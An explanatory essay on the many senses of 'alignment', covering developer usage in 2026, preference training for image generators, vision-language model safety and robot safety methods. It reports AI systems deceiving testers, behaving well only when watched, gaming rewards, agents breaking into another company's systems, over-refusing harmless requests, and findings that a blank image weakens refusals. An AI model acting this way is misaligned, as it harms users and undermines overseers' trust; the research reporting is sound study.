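*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* argues that this loose usage makes AI systems seem safer than they are. According to the post, when a developer calls a model aligned, this only means that the model seems aligned to the developer. Telling that a system is trustworthy is a further problem, which the post calls assurance and considers possibly much harder. Current models also misbehave at times, so the useful question is how aligned a system has to be, which nobody knows.

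*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* also warns against assuming that success with today's models will carry over to future ones. A translation app only has to translate when asked, but people might let an autonomous agent act for long periods without checking on it. Small differences between its values and theirs could then matter a great deal. Smarter systems might also deceive their testers. Even perfect alignment would not settle whose intentions the system serves, and a company might align it to profit.

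Other safety researchers want to keep the word for good intentions. In one online exchange, a participant objected to calling an AI aligned if it longed to kill everyone and held back only because it couldn't get away with it. Another, who remembered MIRI's choice of the word, replied that English already has "benevolent" and "well-intentioned" for that. The second participant argued that two countries can be aligned without caring much about each other, and that engineers align parts that have no intentions. They had given up on a single meaning and recommended saying whether one means intent or outcomes.

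The objection is still useful, even though the reply is right about English. Two countries whose interests happen to coincide may quarrel as soon as circumstances change. Similarly, an AI whose good behaviour depends on being watched may behave badly when no one is watching.

Ouyang and colleagues argue that working on existing models shows researchers what works and what doesn't, and forces them to keep up with the technology. They say earlier alignment research had been rather abstract, limited to theory, small artificial problems and public text collections. They concede that their approach doesn't directly address problems specific to systems more capable than people, but RLHF is a building block in several proposals for aligning those systems too. They describe their own models as "neither fully aligned nor fully safe".

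This is a good defence of the research but doesn't fully justify the word "alignment". Someone could agree that training on people's choices was worth doing and still think "preference training" would have been a better name. The complaint about false reassurance applies less to Ouyang and colleagues, who said who their raters were and listed their models' failures, than to later readers. Someone who hears only that a model has "been through alignment" doesn't learn who rated its answers or how it fails.

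One possible compromise appears in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a review of a model from the AI company Anthropic on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. The review covers everyday behaviour under "mundane alignment" and sabotage, deception and catastrophic risks under "frontier alignment". This division helps readers see which kind of evidence they are getting, although a model's everyday behaviour may also be evidence about the larger risks.

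### How developers use the word in 2026

Anthropic uses "alignment" for both a test score and a type of risk. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the company calls its automated behavioural audit "the most comprehensive alignment test we run". The audit puts the model through thousands of simulated scenarios. Claude Opus 5.5 got the best scores of any model so far, though Anthropic says its alignment testing still has limits. In the model's *System Card* (2026), a document of test results, Anthropic judges the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment to be "low". Scores can improve from one model to the next while the risk stays the same, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves.

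Under "agentic safety", the system card also reports tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent that carries out tasks on a computer, without the additional safeguards that Anthropic applies in its products. The model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models that the company evaluated. This result is compatible with the audit result if the audit and the refusal tests measure different things. They could if the audit measures intent alignment, because a model that helps a malicious user is doing what that user wants. The best alignment score therefore does not show that a model is the safest in every respect.

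Outside testing doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic's announcement lists METR among the outside organisations that tested Opus 5.5 before its release. But METR looked mainly at whether the model could greatly speed up AI research, and says its summary doesn't try to assess whether the model has particular alignment properties (METR, 2026).

At OpenAI, "alignment" can mean a kind of training. In July 2026, AI agents from an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (The Indian Express, 2026) describes the guidelines for reinforcement learning that OpenAI published in September, which cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training includes checking the training data and making sure that models don't earn rewards for cheating, such as exploiting a flaw in a test instead of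 doing the task. OpenAI also recommends tracking whether models recognise that they are being tested, since their good behaviour is weaker evidence if they do.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) uses "alignment" in yet another sense, as one of several layers of protection that are combined in case one fails. The company requires "stronger evidence of aligned behavior" throughout training and says it has held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolated computer systems because it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm".

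In that sentence, "alignment" is closer to its older meaning, a property that a system may or may not have. The sentence would make no sense if alignment were only a training stage, which a company can complete on schedule. OpenAI also distinguishes alignment from containing a model on isolated computers, much as Christiano distinguished it from the secure box.

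## Image generators and vision-language models, where the senses meet

Soon after InstructGPT, researchers began to use preference training on systems that make or interpret pictures. People in this field already used "alignment" for the fit between images and text, so one paper could now contain two senses of the word. For example, *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2023) reports that its scoring program was "better aligned with human assessments of alignment" than CLIP. "Aligned" here means that the program's scores matched people's judgments, and "alignment" means that a picture shows what its prompt describes.

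Most current image generators are *diffusion models*. To train one, a program adds random noise to pictures and adjusts a network to remove the noise. To make a new picture, the trained network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, guided by the prompt. Researchers use "alignment" for three things in these models.

| What should agree | What training rewards | How researchers score it |
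|---|---|---|
| The picture and the prompt | Pictures that show what the user asked for | Raters' yes-or-no judgments, or CLIP similarity |
| The picture and people's taste | Pictures that people choose over others | Raters' choices, or a program that predicts them |
| The generator's internal features and another network's | Similar embeddings for the same part of an image | Similarity measures, plus the quality of the pictures |

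### Does the picture match the prompt?

Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, often drew the wrong number of objects. Lee and colleagues wrote about 2,700 prompts for it by combining an object with a number, a colour or a background, as in "two green dogs in a city". The generator made about 27,500 pictures from these prompts, and people marked each picture good or bad according to whether it matched its prompt. They marked 70 percent of the pictures good when the prompt specified only a colour, but 34 percent when it specified only a number.

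The researchers then trained a reward function to predict these marks from the CLIP embeddings of the picture and the prompt. For each good picture, they also generated false prompts, such as "blue dog" and "green dog" for a picture of a red dog, and trained the function to pick out the true one. These false prompts supply near misses, which rarely occur by chance in CLIP's training batches.

Finally, they adjusted the generator to make high-scoring pictures more likely. Each picture's influence was proportional to its reward, so one that scored 0.9 counted nine times as much as one that scored 0.1. They mixed in ordinary training on web images to keep the pictures looking natural.

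Nine raters compared the old and new generators on 120 prompts, half of which named objects absent from the training data. For half the prompts, at least seven raters thought the new generator's pictures matched the prompt better. Image quality fell slightly. At least seven raters preferred the old generator's image quality for 15 percent of the prompts, and the new one's for 10 percent. Lee and colleagues compare this loss to the alignment tax in language models.

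Much of the benefit was available without changing the generator. When the researchers had the original model make 16 pictures per prompt and kept the four with the highest rewards, those four beat a random four by the seven-vote margin on 46 percent of the prompts, with no loss of quality. The drawback is that the model has to generate the extra pictures every time.

This uses the method of preference training, but the raters answered a question that usually has a right answer, such as whether the picture contains two dogs, rather than saying what they liked.

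### Which picture do people prefer?

A developer can also show people two pictures and ask which is better. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how, in 2023, Bram Wallace and colleagues adapted DPO to diffusion models. DPO needs no separate reward model.

DPO compares the probabilities of two answers, but the probability that a diffusion model will produce a given picture is hard to calculate. Diffusion-DPO therefore uses the model's error in removing noise instead. Training reduces this error, relative to the starting model's, more on the preferred picture than on the rejected one. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) lists several later variants, including one that learns from single pictures instead of pairs.

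People tend to prefer attractive pictures, so a reward model trained on their preferences may favour an attractive picture even when the user asked for an unattractive one. In *Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions to ask for qualities such as poor lighting or clashing colours. They made one picture from each original caption and one from its rewrite, then tested whether reward models could tell which picture fitted the rewrite. HPSv3, which predicts people's preferences, chose correctly only 38 percent of the time, worse than guessing. CLIP, which has no preference training, was right 91 percent of the time. The reference answers came from a large vision-language model whose judgments agreed well with people's.

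HPSv3 did even worse with emotions. When the prompt described anger, it scored an angry face above a happy one 19 percent of the time. Its training data help explain why. According to Guo and colleagues, HPSv3's developers used only pairs of pictures on which nearly all raters agreed, which discards most evidence of unusual tastes.

The results for other models were less extreme. PickScore, an older reward model, chose the right picture 85 percent of the time. Training a generator with PickScore did not make it significantly less likely to produce the picture that fitted the rewritten prompt. DanceFlux, a generator trained with a different preference score and CLIP, did much worse. About 64 percent of the time, its picture for the rewritten prompt fitted that prompt no better than its picture for the original caption did.

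Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may make attractive pictures by default, but they object when that default overrides an explicit request. The objection is strong, because a user who types "blurred" has already said what they want. One response is to adapt the generator to each user's tastes instead of the population's average, using methods described in *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025).

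### One prompt, three different winners

Suppose a user asks for "a blurred, badly lit phone photo of injured people outside a railway station after an explosion". The developer has a safety rule against realistic pictures of invented attacks, because somebody could pass them off as news. The generator produces three pictures, with these invented scores:

| Picture | Match with prompt (CLIP similarity) | Visual appeal, 1 to 10 | Allowed by the rule? |
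|---|---|---|---|
| A: dark and blurred, with injured people | 0.34 | 3 | No |
| B: sharp and dramatically lit, with injured people | 0.29 | 7 | No |
| C: the station on an ordinary day | 0.21 | 6 | Yes |

Picture A is the most faithful, B is the most attractive, and only C is allowed. A's blur makes it ugly but also more dangerous, because the picture looks like something a frightened passenger might have filmed.

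Combining the scores doesn't remove the conflict. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) rewards a picture only if its CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeds a threshold, and then factors visual appeal into the combined reward. At a threshold of 0.25, A and B both pass, and B wins on appeal although A is more faithful. At 0.30, A wins. C doesn't win at any threshold, because neither score measures what somebody might do with the picture.

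*Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026) describes training an image generator with separate rewards for matching the prompt, for aesthetic quality and for portraits. The prompt-matching reward ignores beauty, but the portrait reward favours attractive faces, so accuracy and appeal could conflict again when a user asks for a plain or exhausted face.

Safety labels can be wrong too. Guo and colleagues report that earlier safety researchers labelled some images as "self-harm" or "violence" only because they showed negative emotions. A generator trained to avoid images with those labels might refuse to draw a harmless sad face.

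### Matching another network's features

The third use of "alignment" in image generators concerns representations. Yu, Kwak and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Alignment for Generation*, noticed that diffusion models slowly learn features that resemble those of networks built to recognise images. Their method, REPA, speeds this up by copying from DINOv2, a vision network trained without labels:

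1. DINOv2 takes a clean image and produces an embedding for each small patch of it.
2. The generator takes a noisy version of the same image. A small extra network converts the generator's features from an early layer into embeddings that can be compared with DINOv2's.
3. The training program measures the similarity between the two embeddings of each patch and averages the results.
4. It subtracts a multiple of this average from the usual loss, so training rewards the generator both for removing noise and for matching DINOv2.

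If the usual loss is 0.80, the average similarity is 0.6 and the multiple is 0.5, the total loss is 0.80 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.50. DINOv2 itself doesn't change.

Yu and colleagues measured picture quality with FID, which compares a collection of generated pictures with real ones and gives lower scores to better results. Their largest generator reached 8.3 after 7 million training steps without REPA, and 7.9 after 400,000 steps with it. They therefore claim that REPA made training more than 17.5 times faster.

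More recognisable features did not always produce better pictures. In a smaller generator, applying the extra loss at the 8th layer gave an FID of 10.0, and a simple classifier named the object from the features 68 percent of the time. Applying it at the 16th layer raised the classifier's accuracy to 71 percent but worsened the FID to 12.1. Yu and colleagues suggest that the later layers need to be left unconstrained to model fine detail.

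Later work has revised the original explanation of why REPA helps. The REPA paper found that vision networks with better recognition scores were generally better to copy. *What matters for Representation Alignment* (2025) argues that the benefit comes instead from spatial structure, meaning which patches of an image the vision network treats as similar to one another. *Beyond Point-Wise Matching* (2026) reports that this finding is based on 27 vision networks, and adds that comparing patches one at a time captures the structure poorly. It proposes also matching the relations between patches, an idea close to representational similarity analysis.

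REPA's loss doesn't measure whether an image is what anyone wanted. In the main experiments, the generator received an object category, such as a breed of dog, instead of a written prompt. A generator could match DINOv2 closely and still draw three dogs for a user who asked for two. Better features might even make picture A in the railway example more convincing.

### False statements about pictures

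Vision-language models work in the other direction, taking a picture and writing text. LLaVA, a well-known early one, runs a picture through CLIP's image encoder, converts the result into embeddings of the kind its language model uses for words, and feeds them to that model along with the user's question. LLaVA often described things that weren't there. When asked the gender of the person riding a motorcycle, it answered that the rider was a woman, but the motorcycle was parked with nobody on it.

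Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, blame such statements on misalignment between the image and text modalities. They tried to correct this with preference training, collecting 10,000 comparisons for about $3,000. In each comparison, people chose the answer with fewer false statements about the image, or the more helpful answer if the two were equally accurate. Their reward model uses the same loss formula as InstructGPT's.

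The first attempts went wrong because the reward model, like the model it was supposed to correct, sometimes failed to notice that an answer didn't fit the image. The language model also earned higher rewards by writing longer answers. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the reward model extra facts, such as five human-written captions of the image. They also penalised longer answers, as well as wrong answers to questions with a known answer. The table shows results for the smaller of their two models, and higher scores are better.

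| Training | General helpfulness (LLaVA-Bench) | Avoiding false statements (MMHal-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Better example conversations only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Plus ordinary preference training | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| Plus the version with extra facts | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary preference training made the answers more helpful, as judged by GPT-4, but not more accurate. The version with extra facts improved both, though the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the captions from that of the penalties. Better example conversations had already raised the accuracy score from 1.3 to 1.8, more than preference training added.

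One of the paper's examples shows how a more detailed answer can go beyond the evidence. The model identified a photograph as the baggage claim of George Bush Intercontinental Airport in Houston. According to the reference answer, the evidence was a sign welcoming visitors to Houston, which has more than one airport.

"Misalignment between modalities" is also an imprecise explanation, because Sun and colleagues scored false statements and did not measure how well the image embeddings fitted the word embeddings. They mention two more specific causes. GPT-4 wrote LLaVA's example conversations from captions and object positions, without seeing the pictures, so some of the examples were wrong. Training a model to imitate answers about details it can't make out also teaches it to guess.

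### What carries over between the senses

The methods carry over easily from one sense of alignment to another. Researchers can use preference training to make a model count more accurately, produce more beautiful images or answer more truthfully, depending on what they ask the raters. CLIP's embeddings serve as the input to Lee and colleagues' reward function and as LLaVA's visual input.

The failures of language-model alignment also appear in vision-language models. Sun and colleagues' model was rewarded for longer answers, and their smaller model lost a little accuracy on a general test of image understanding, a loss they compare to the alignment tax.

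A model that is aligned in one sense may not be aligned in another. A vision-language model could be perfectly aligned with images, in that it never misdescribes a photograph, and still help a stalker find a stranger's home by reading the street sign behind them. Its accuracy would make it more dangerous than a model that misread the sign.

### When a picture weakens a refusal

A language model that has learned to refuse harmful requests may stop refusing them when it becomes part of a vision-language model. In *Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2024) tested this with 1,110 harmful written requests, each paired with a harmless, irrelevant picture. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA gave unsafe answers to 1.9 percent of the requests without the pictures and 61.5 percent with them. For a larger version, the rates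 were 0.7 and 31.8 percent.

The content of the picture made little difference. The smaller model's rate was still 56.9 percent with a blank image, but it was 5.5 percent when a written caption replaced the picture. The effect was much smaller on a second collection of harmful requests, where unsafe answers rose from 12.7 to 21.5 percent.

Liu and colleagues attribute this to a shift in the model's internal representations. The language model learned to refuse requests by training on text alone. Adding any image moves the whole request's embedding into a different region, where the learned refusals work less well. The separation resembles CLIP's modality gap, and they suspect a similar cause, since the vision and language parts were trained separately.

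The repair moves the embedding back. In two dimensions, suppose a request's embedding is (1, 2) as text alone and (4, 1) with a blank image. Subtracting the second from the first gives a correction of (−3, 1). If the same request with a real picture is at (5, 3), the correction moves it to (2, 4). That is the text-only position plus whatever the real picture added beyond a blank one. The correction therefore removes the effect of simply having a picture while keeping the information in it.

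The correction reduced the smaller LLaVA's share of unsafe answers from 61.5 to 3.2 percent and lowered its scores on two tests of usefulness by about two points each. Doubling the correction shifted the embeddings too far and made the model's answers worse. Retraining on examples of safe behaviour did at least as well for this model, but it required collecting the examples.

Reversing the shift restored most of the refusals, which is good evidence that the shift contributes to the problem but doesn't show which part of it matters. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (2025) divides the shift into a component that makes unsafe requests look safe to the model and a remainder that carries visual information, and removes only the first.

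Some newer models were still less likely to refuse a harmful request when it included an image. *MMAligner* (2026) found that the refusal rates of Qwen2.5-VL and Llama-V dropped from about 80 percent for text to below 50 percent with an image. A check of whether the models' answers addressed the request suggested that they had recognised it but failed to refuse.

### When a picture causes a refusal

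In other models, a picture has the opposite effect. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Uncontrolled Variable*, sent the same written requests to several models with and without a blank image. Some requests were harmful, and others were harmless but touched on sensitive subjects such as privacy or self-harm. The table shows the results for four commercial models, out of 100 requests of each kind.

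| Model | Harmless requests refused, without → with blank image | Harmful requests answered, without → with blank image |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12 → 63 | 18 → 0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 12 → 46 | 6 → 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 11 → 34 | 11 → 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16 → 13 | 14 → 13 |

For three of the models, the blank image prevented some harmful answers but caused many more refusals of harmless requests. Ordinary requests about neutral subjects were almost unaffected, except in Flash-Lite. Among the models that anyone can download, Pixtral 12B became less safe, answering 81 out of 100 harmful requests with the blank image and 48 without it, while others hardly changed.

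More caution could be reasonable if people tend to attach images to riskier requests. Zhang and colleagues couldn't test whether they do, but they note that such a policy should treat all uninformative images alike. Flash-Lite, however, refused 22 more harmless requests out of 100 with a black image than with a white one. Telling the three affected models to ignore the image removed only 6 to 12 percentage points of the increase in refusals.

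These results revise Liu and colleagues' finding but don't necessarily contradict their explanation. An image could shift a request's embedding away from the region where one model refuses and toward the region where another does. Zhang and colleagues couldn't check this because they couldn't look inside the commercial models. Their results also appear to conflict with *MMAligner*, which found that a blank image made no significant difference to the version of Qwen2.5-VL it tested. But pictures that form part of a harmful request may weaken refusals even in a model that a blank image doesn't affect.

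Safety instructions can also stop a model from reporting what is in an image. In *When Safety Overrides Vision*, Gupta and Chakraborty (2026) gave vision-language models the same images and questions with and without such instructions. When given the instructions, the models often declined to answer questions they answered correctly without them. The visual information was still in the models, and suppressing the representations associated with refusal restored the answers. Counting only correct answers would have made these refusals look like failures of vision.

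## A robot that sees, reads and acts

A vision-language model that misreads a picture writes a wrong sentence, but when a similar model controls a robot arm, the same mistake can break something or hurt someone. The robot also has to get its geometry right, so it can fail in every sense of "alignment" discussed so far.

Roboticists had a formal definition of value alignment years before language models controlled robots. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined it as a game between a human and a robot. Stuart Russell, a co-author, had described the value alignment problem in a 2014 essay.

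### A game with one shared reward

An older method, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a person's reward function from how the person behaves. A robot could then pursue the same reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see two flaws in this plan. A robot that watches people make coffee every morning might end up wanting coffee for itself. The method also assumes that people act as efficiently as they can, which rules out stopping to show the robot where the spare coffee is.

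Their alternative, *cooperative inverse reinforcement learning* or CIRL, is a game with these parts:

- a set of possible states of the world, and a set of actions for each player
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions
- a reward function that depends on the state, both actions and some parameters θ, and gives both players the same reward
- a starting distribution over states and values of θ, which both players know, although only the human knows the true θ
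- a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less

On each turn, both players see the state, choose their actions and see what the other did. Because the robot's reward is the human's reward, the robot has a reason to learn θ, and the human has a reason to teach the robot.

Performing a task well may not be the best way to teach it. In one of the paper's examples, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1. The person first makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each.

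Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person likes staples slightly better. An expert who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1.00. But a robot that expects expert behaviour learns from the two staples only that θ is below 0.5. Its average guess is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, worth 45.9 to the person. If the person makes one of each, the robot concludes that θ is 0.5 and makes 50 of each, worth 50, so the person gives up 0.02 on their own items and gains 4.1 from the robot's.

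By the same calculation, making one of each is best whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or about 0.45 and 0.55. An expert would make one of each only when θ is exactly 0.5.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then compared teaching with expert performance using a simulated robot on a grid. The value of each square depended on its distance from 3 or 10 fixed points. In the first half of a run, a demonstrator steered while the robot watched. In the second half, the robot started from a random square and acted on what it had learned. The expert demonstrator went straight to the best area and stayed there, which taught the robot little about the rest of the map. In their example, the teaching demonstrator visited both of the good areas.

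Teaching did better on all three measures across 500 random settings of θ. One measure was regret, the reward the robot loses by acting on its guess of θ instead of the true value. The teaching demonstrations worked best when the robot expected a fairly good demonstrator, rather than a perfect or random one. A program computed both kinds of demonstration, so the experiment shows how a person ought to teach such a robot but not how people actually behave.

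*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) solved larger games, including one about cooking. In the cooking game, the person sometimes does best to wait, because picking up an ingredient might mislead the robot about which recipe she wants. The paper describes its methods as still far from value alignment in the real world.

A CIRL robot meets Christiano's definition from its first move, because it is trying to get the human what she wants, even though it doesn't yet know what that is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that misalignment in AI comes entirely from this lack of information, since designers who knew the right reward function could program it in. That assumption was natural for a robot with an explicit reward function, but it is less reliable for a large neural network, which, as Christiano pointed out, may not be trying to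 get what its training rewarded.

### What the robot has to notice

The robot in the grid simulation knew in advance which features of a square could affect its value, but a robot in a kitchen doesn't start with a list of relevant features. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) argues that a robot must represent the features of a task that people care about before it can learn the right reward.

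One of their examples is a robot that carries a mug of coffee. The user cares about the efficiency of the route, the angle of the mug, and the mug's distance from the user's belongings. Suppose the robot represents only the route's length and the mug's tilt, and must choose between two 80-centimetre routes that keep the mug level, one of which passes over a laptop. The routes have the same length and tilt, so any reward function built on those two features must give them the same score. More feedback could make things worse. If the user pushes the arm onto a 95-centimetre detour around the laptop, the robot may conclude that the user likes long routes.

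Designers can't list every feature that might matter to someone. A neural network can learn features directly from camera images, but it may pick up irrelevant ones, such as the colour of the tablecloth in the training examples. Bobu and colleagues conclude that more structured representations match people's own representations better but take more human effort to build.

They propose to measure the match with this formula:

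alignment = −min_F Σ ‖Fᵀφ_R − φ_H‖² − λ × (number of robot features)

Here φ_R lists the robot's features for a situation and φ_H lists the person's. F is the linear map that best recovers the person's features from the robot's. The last term penalises the robot for keeping features it doesn't need. The sum resembles the error between two laser scans, but F may stretch and mix the features as well as rotate them. Nobody can observe φ_H directly, so the robot has to estimate it from what people do and say.

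Like an RSA score, this score doesn't depend on what the person wants. *What Matters to You?* (2023) therefore treats choosing a visual representation and choosing a reward as two separate problems for the robot. *Maximizing Alignment with Minimal Feedback* (2024) addresses the first by using people's preferences to adjust the robot's visual representation to match its user's.

### Four senses in one model

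A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf" and outputs movements. All four senses of alignment apply to it.

Geometric alignment relates the camera's coordinates to the arm's. Calibration finds the rotation and shift between them, as registration does for two scans. If the estimated camera direction is off by one degree, an object 1.15 metres away appears about 2 centimetres from its true position. A VLA that goes straight from images to movements may have no separate calibration step. It then has to learn this relation during training, and moving the camera afterwards can make the learned relation inaccurate.

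In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated set of safety tests and 19,664 training examples of collision-free movements. For each task, a person specified a few key positions of the gripper relative to the object. A program converted these positions and those of the obstacles into coordinates relative to the robot's base, then planned a path between the key positions. The researchers also varied the camera's position in the training examples to make models less sensitive to it.

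Correspondence connects words to objects and their parts. A robot that hears "pick up the knife by the handle" has to find the knife and its handle. One group of tests in *LIBERO-Safety* checks whether a robot finds the safe part of an object to grip. Cui and colleagues attribute the models' limited success on their benchmark partly to what they call "semantic misalignment".

Representational alignment can give a VLA a better sense of depth. *Spatial Forcing* (2025) feeds several views of a scene into VGGT, the network that VGGT-SLAM used to build maps. It then adds a loss term that trains the VLA's internal features to resemble VGGT's, much as REPA does for image generators. This worked best when applied to fairly deep layers, but not the deepest. VGGT isn't needed once training ends, so the robot runs no slower. But a VLA with features like VGGT's may still reach for the wrong place, because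 the added term doesn't measure where the arm goes.

In the value sense, alignment concerns what the robot does, and researchers try to improve it by training on preferences or safety costs. *GRAPE* (2024) has "preference alignment" in its full title. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) says that GRAPE mainly aimed to make robots better at their tasks and more adaptable, without explicit limits on unsafe behaviour, but *SafeDojo* (2026) lists GRAPE among the methods that bring safety into training. Both descriptions could be right, since people or programs can rank safer movements higher without setting a limit on unsafe ones.

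Preference training can make robots safer when the preferences are based on safety. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used direct preference optimization (DPO) to train the vision-language-action model π0.5 on labels showing which of its attempts were safe. On one set of simulated tasks, the share of attempts that stayed within all the safety limits rose from 85.0 to 90.8 percent.

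### Putting a price on collisions

Zhang and colleagues call their method safety alignment. They motivate it by the need to align robots with "human values and safety", but what they train the robot to avoid is a specific list of hazards:

- getting stuck or colliding repeatedly in a narrow corner
- hitting something that the robot saw earlier but can't see now
- damaging fragile things near the object it is handling
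- knocking down something precarious, such as a knife on an edge
- touching dangerous equipment, such as a hot stove

Each violation costs 1. The robot has to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its average total cost below a limit.

The training program enforces the limit by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violation. Suppose one way of fetching a vase earns a reward of 10 with five violations on average, and a slower way earns 8 with one violation. With a penalty of 0.2 per violation, the fast way scores higher, 9 to 7.8, but with a penalty of 1, the slow way does, 7 to 5. The program raises the penalty while the average number of violations is above the limit and lowers it when the average falls below.

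Zhang and colleagues set the limit at 20 percent of the cost of FLaRe, a method that trains robots only to complete their tasks. They chose it by experiment, not by asking people how many collisions they would accept.

The researchers started from SPOC, a model that had learned by imitation, and trained SafeVLA in simulated homes drawn from a collection of 150,000. They compared SafeVLA with SPOC, FLaRe and a version of FLaRe with a fixed penalty for violations. Each cell in the table gives the success rate and the average cost per attempt.

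| Method | Find an object | Pick one up | Find and pick up |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, the starting model | 43.0%, 13.5 | 86.0%, 10.3 | 14.0%, 14.0 |
| FLaRe | 82.2%, 12.4 | 91.2%, 7.1 | 60.5%, 43.4 |
| FLaRe with a fixed penalty | 75.0%, 4.8 | 91.8%, 7.5 | 45.0%, 18.2 |
| SafeVLA | 86.5%, 1.9 | 92.8%, 0.4 | 63.7%, 8.1 |

SafeVLA's headline result is an 83.58 percent reduction in cost compared with FLaRe. That figure is based on the summed costs of three tasks, so the last task affects it most. The paper gives SafeVLA's cost on that task as both 8.084 and 8.984, and the higher number would make the reduction about 82 percent. The reported 3.85 percent gain in success is relative and amounts to about 3 percentage points.

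SafeVLA was also safer on tasks that were practically impossible, where its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for FLaRe. The hazards in the training homes helped make the robot safer. When it was trained to find objects in simple rooms without those hazards, its cost in the usual test was 5.0 instead of 1.9.

Zhang and colleagues also ran the trained model on a physical two-armed robot. They say it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no figures. To make the transfer work, they used a separate program to estimate each object's position and orientation, and tuned the simulator's physics to match the real robot's movements. They call this tuning "digital twin alignment". Their safety alignment therefore depended on how well the estimates matched the objects and the simulator matched the robot.

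### Keeping a way out

The penalty in SafeVLA limits the *average* level of unsafe behavior, so a robot can stay within its limit and still occasionally have a serious accident. *VLSA* (2025) objects that this makes safety a soft goal instead of a hard constraint, and that retraining is expensive. It adds a layer that constrains the robot's movements while it runs. *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) keeps the retraining but changes when safety counts.

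ShieldVLA uses a safety margin, a number that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it has broken a rule. A robot can have a positive margin and already be certain to crash. Suppose it is 30 centimetres from a wall but needs 35 centimetres to stop. Its margin is 30 now, but will fall to −5 even if it brakes as hard as it can. ShieldVLA trains a second network, the safety critic, to estimate the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on.

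If the critic estimates that the robot can stay safe, training rewards only progress on the task. Otherwise, training pushes the robot towards safer movements, regardless of progress on the task. The robot needs the critic only during training.

In most of Tayal and Nambi's tests, the margin is a vision-language model's judgment of a camera image rather than a measured distance, because the image doesn't include the distance to the nearest obstacle. The model rates each image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and how much room the robot has. Tayal and Nambi add up the ratings, giving some questions more weight, and adjust the scale using a label for whether anything unsafe happened in that attempt.

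They compared ShieldVLA with SafeVLA on five simulated tasks. They counted an attempt as successful only if the robot reached its goal without any violations, so these success rates aren't comparable with those Zhang and colleagues reported. Each cell again gives the success rate and average cost.

| Task | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Steer a simple car | 22%, 2.7 | 32%, 1.3 |
| Drive a small wheeled robot | 34%, 14.6 | 54%, 6.9 |
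| Reach a place in a home | 59%, 1.8 | 68%, 1.4 |
| Fetch an object in a home | 34%, 9.0 | 49%, 5.5 |
| Reach past an obstacle with an arm | 34%, 13.4 | 45%, 3.5 |

Tayal and Nambi report an average cost reduction of 57 percent, but their published costs show a smaller reduction. The reductions on the five tasks average about 47 percent, and the total cost falls by 55 percent.

ShieldVLA still did better than SafeVLA on every task, and it kept its advantage when Tayal and Nambi changed the colours and lighting. When they replaced the switch between task and safety with a SafeVLA-style penalty but kept the same critic, the wheeled robot's safe success rate fell from 54 to 33 percent, which is good evidence that the switch itself helps. But ShieldVLA failed or broke a rule in more than half of its attempts with the arm, and they haven't yet tested it on a physical robot.

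### Handing over a knife

Suppose someone asks a robot with metal fingers to hand over a kitchen knife. The robot should hold the flat of the blade and offer the handle. The table shows three ways this could go wrong.

| Failure | A check that catches it | Checks that report success |
|---|---|---|
| The fingers close 2 centimetres to one side of the knife | Have the arm touch marked points and measure the error | Whether the robot can identify the knife and its parts |
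| The robot takes the blade for the handle, so it grips the handle and offers the blade | Compare the robot's labels for the two parts with a person's | The touch test; whether a caption fits the scene |
| The robot does everything correctly and gives the knife to a small child | Ask people whether the robot should have handed it over | All of the above |

Counting completed tasks would also reveal the missed knife, but not whether the camera, the arm or the model caused the miss.

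When the robot confuses the blade with the handle and offers the person the blade, its fingers still land exactly where the program aimed them, so the position error is zero. The caption "A robot handing over a knife" is accurate whichever end points at the person. Even a test designed for safe grips could miss the mistake if it always treats the handle as the safe region, because the handle is the right part to hold when cutting bread or putting the knife in a drawer.

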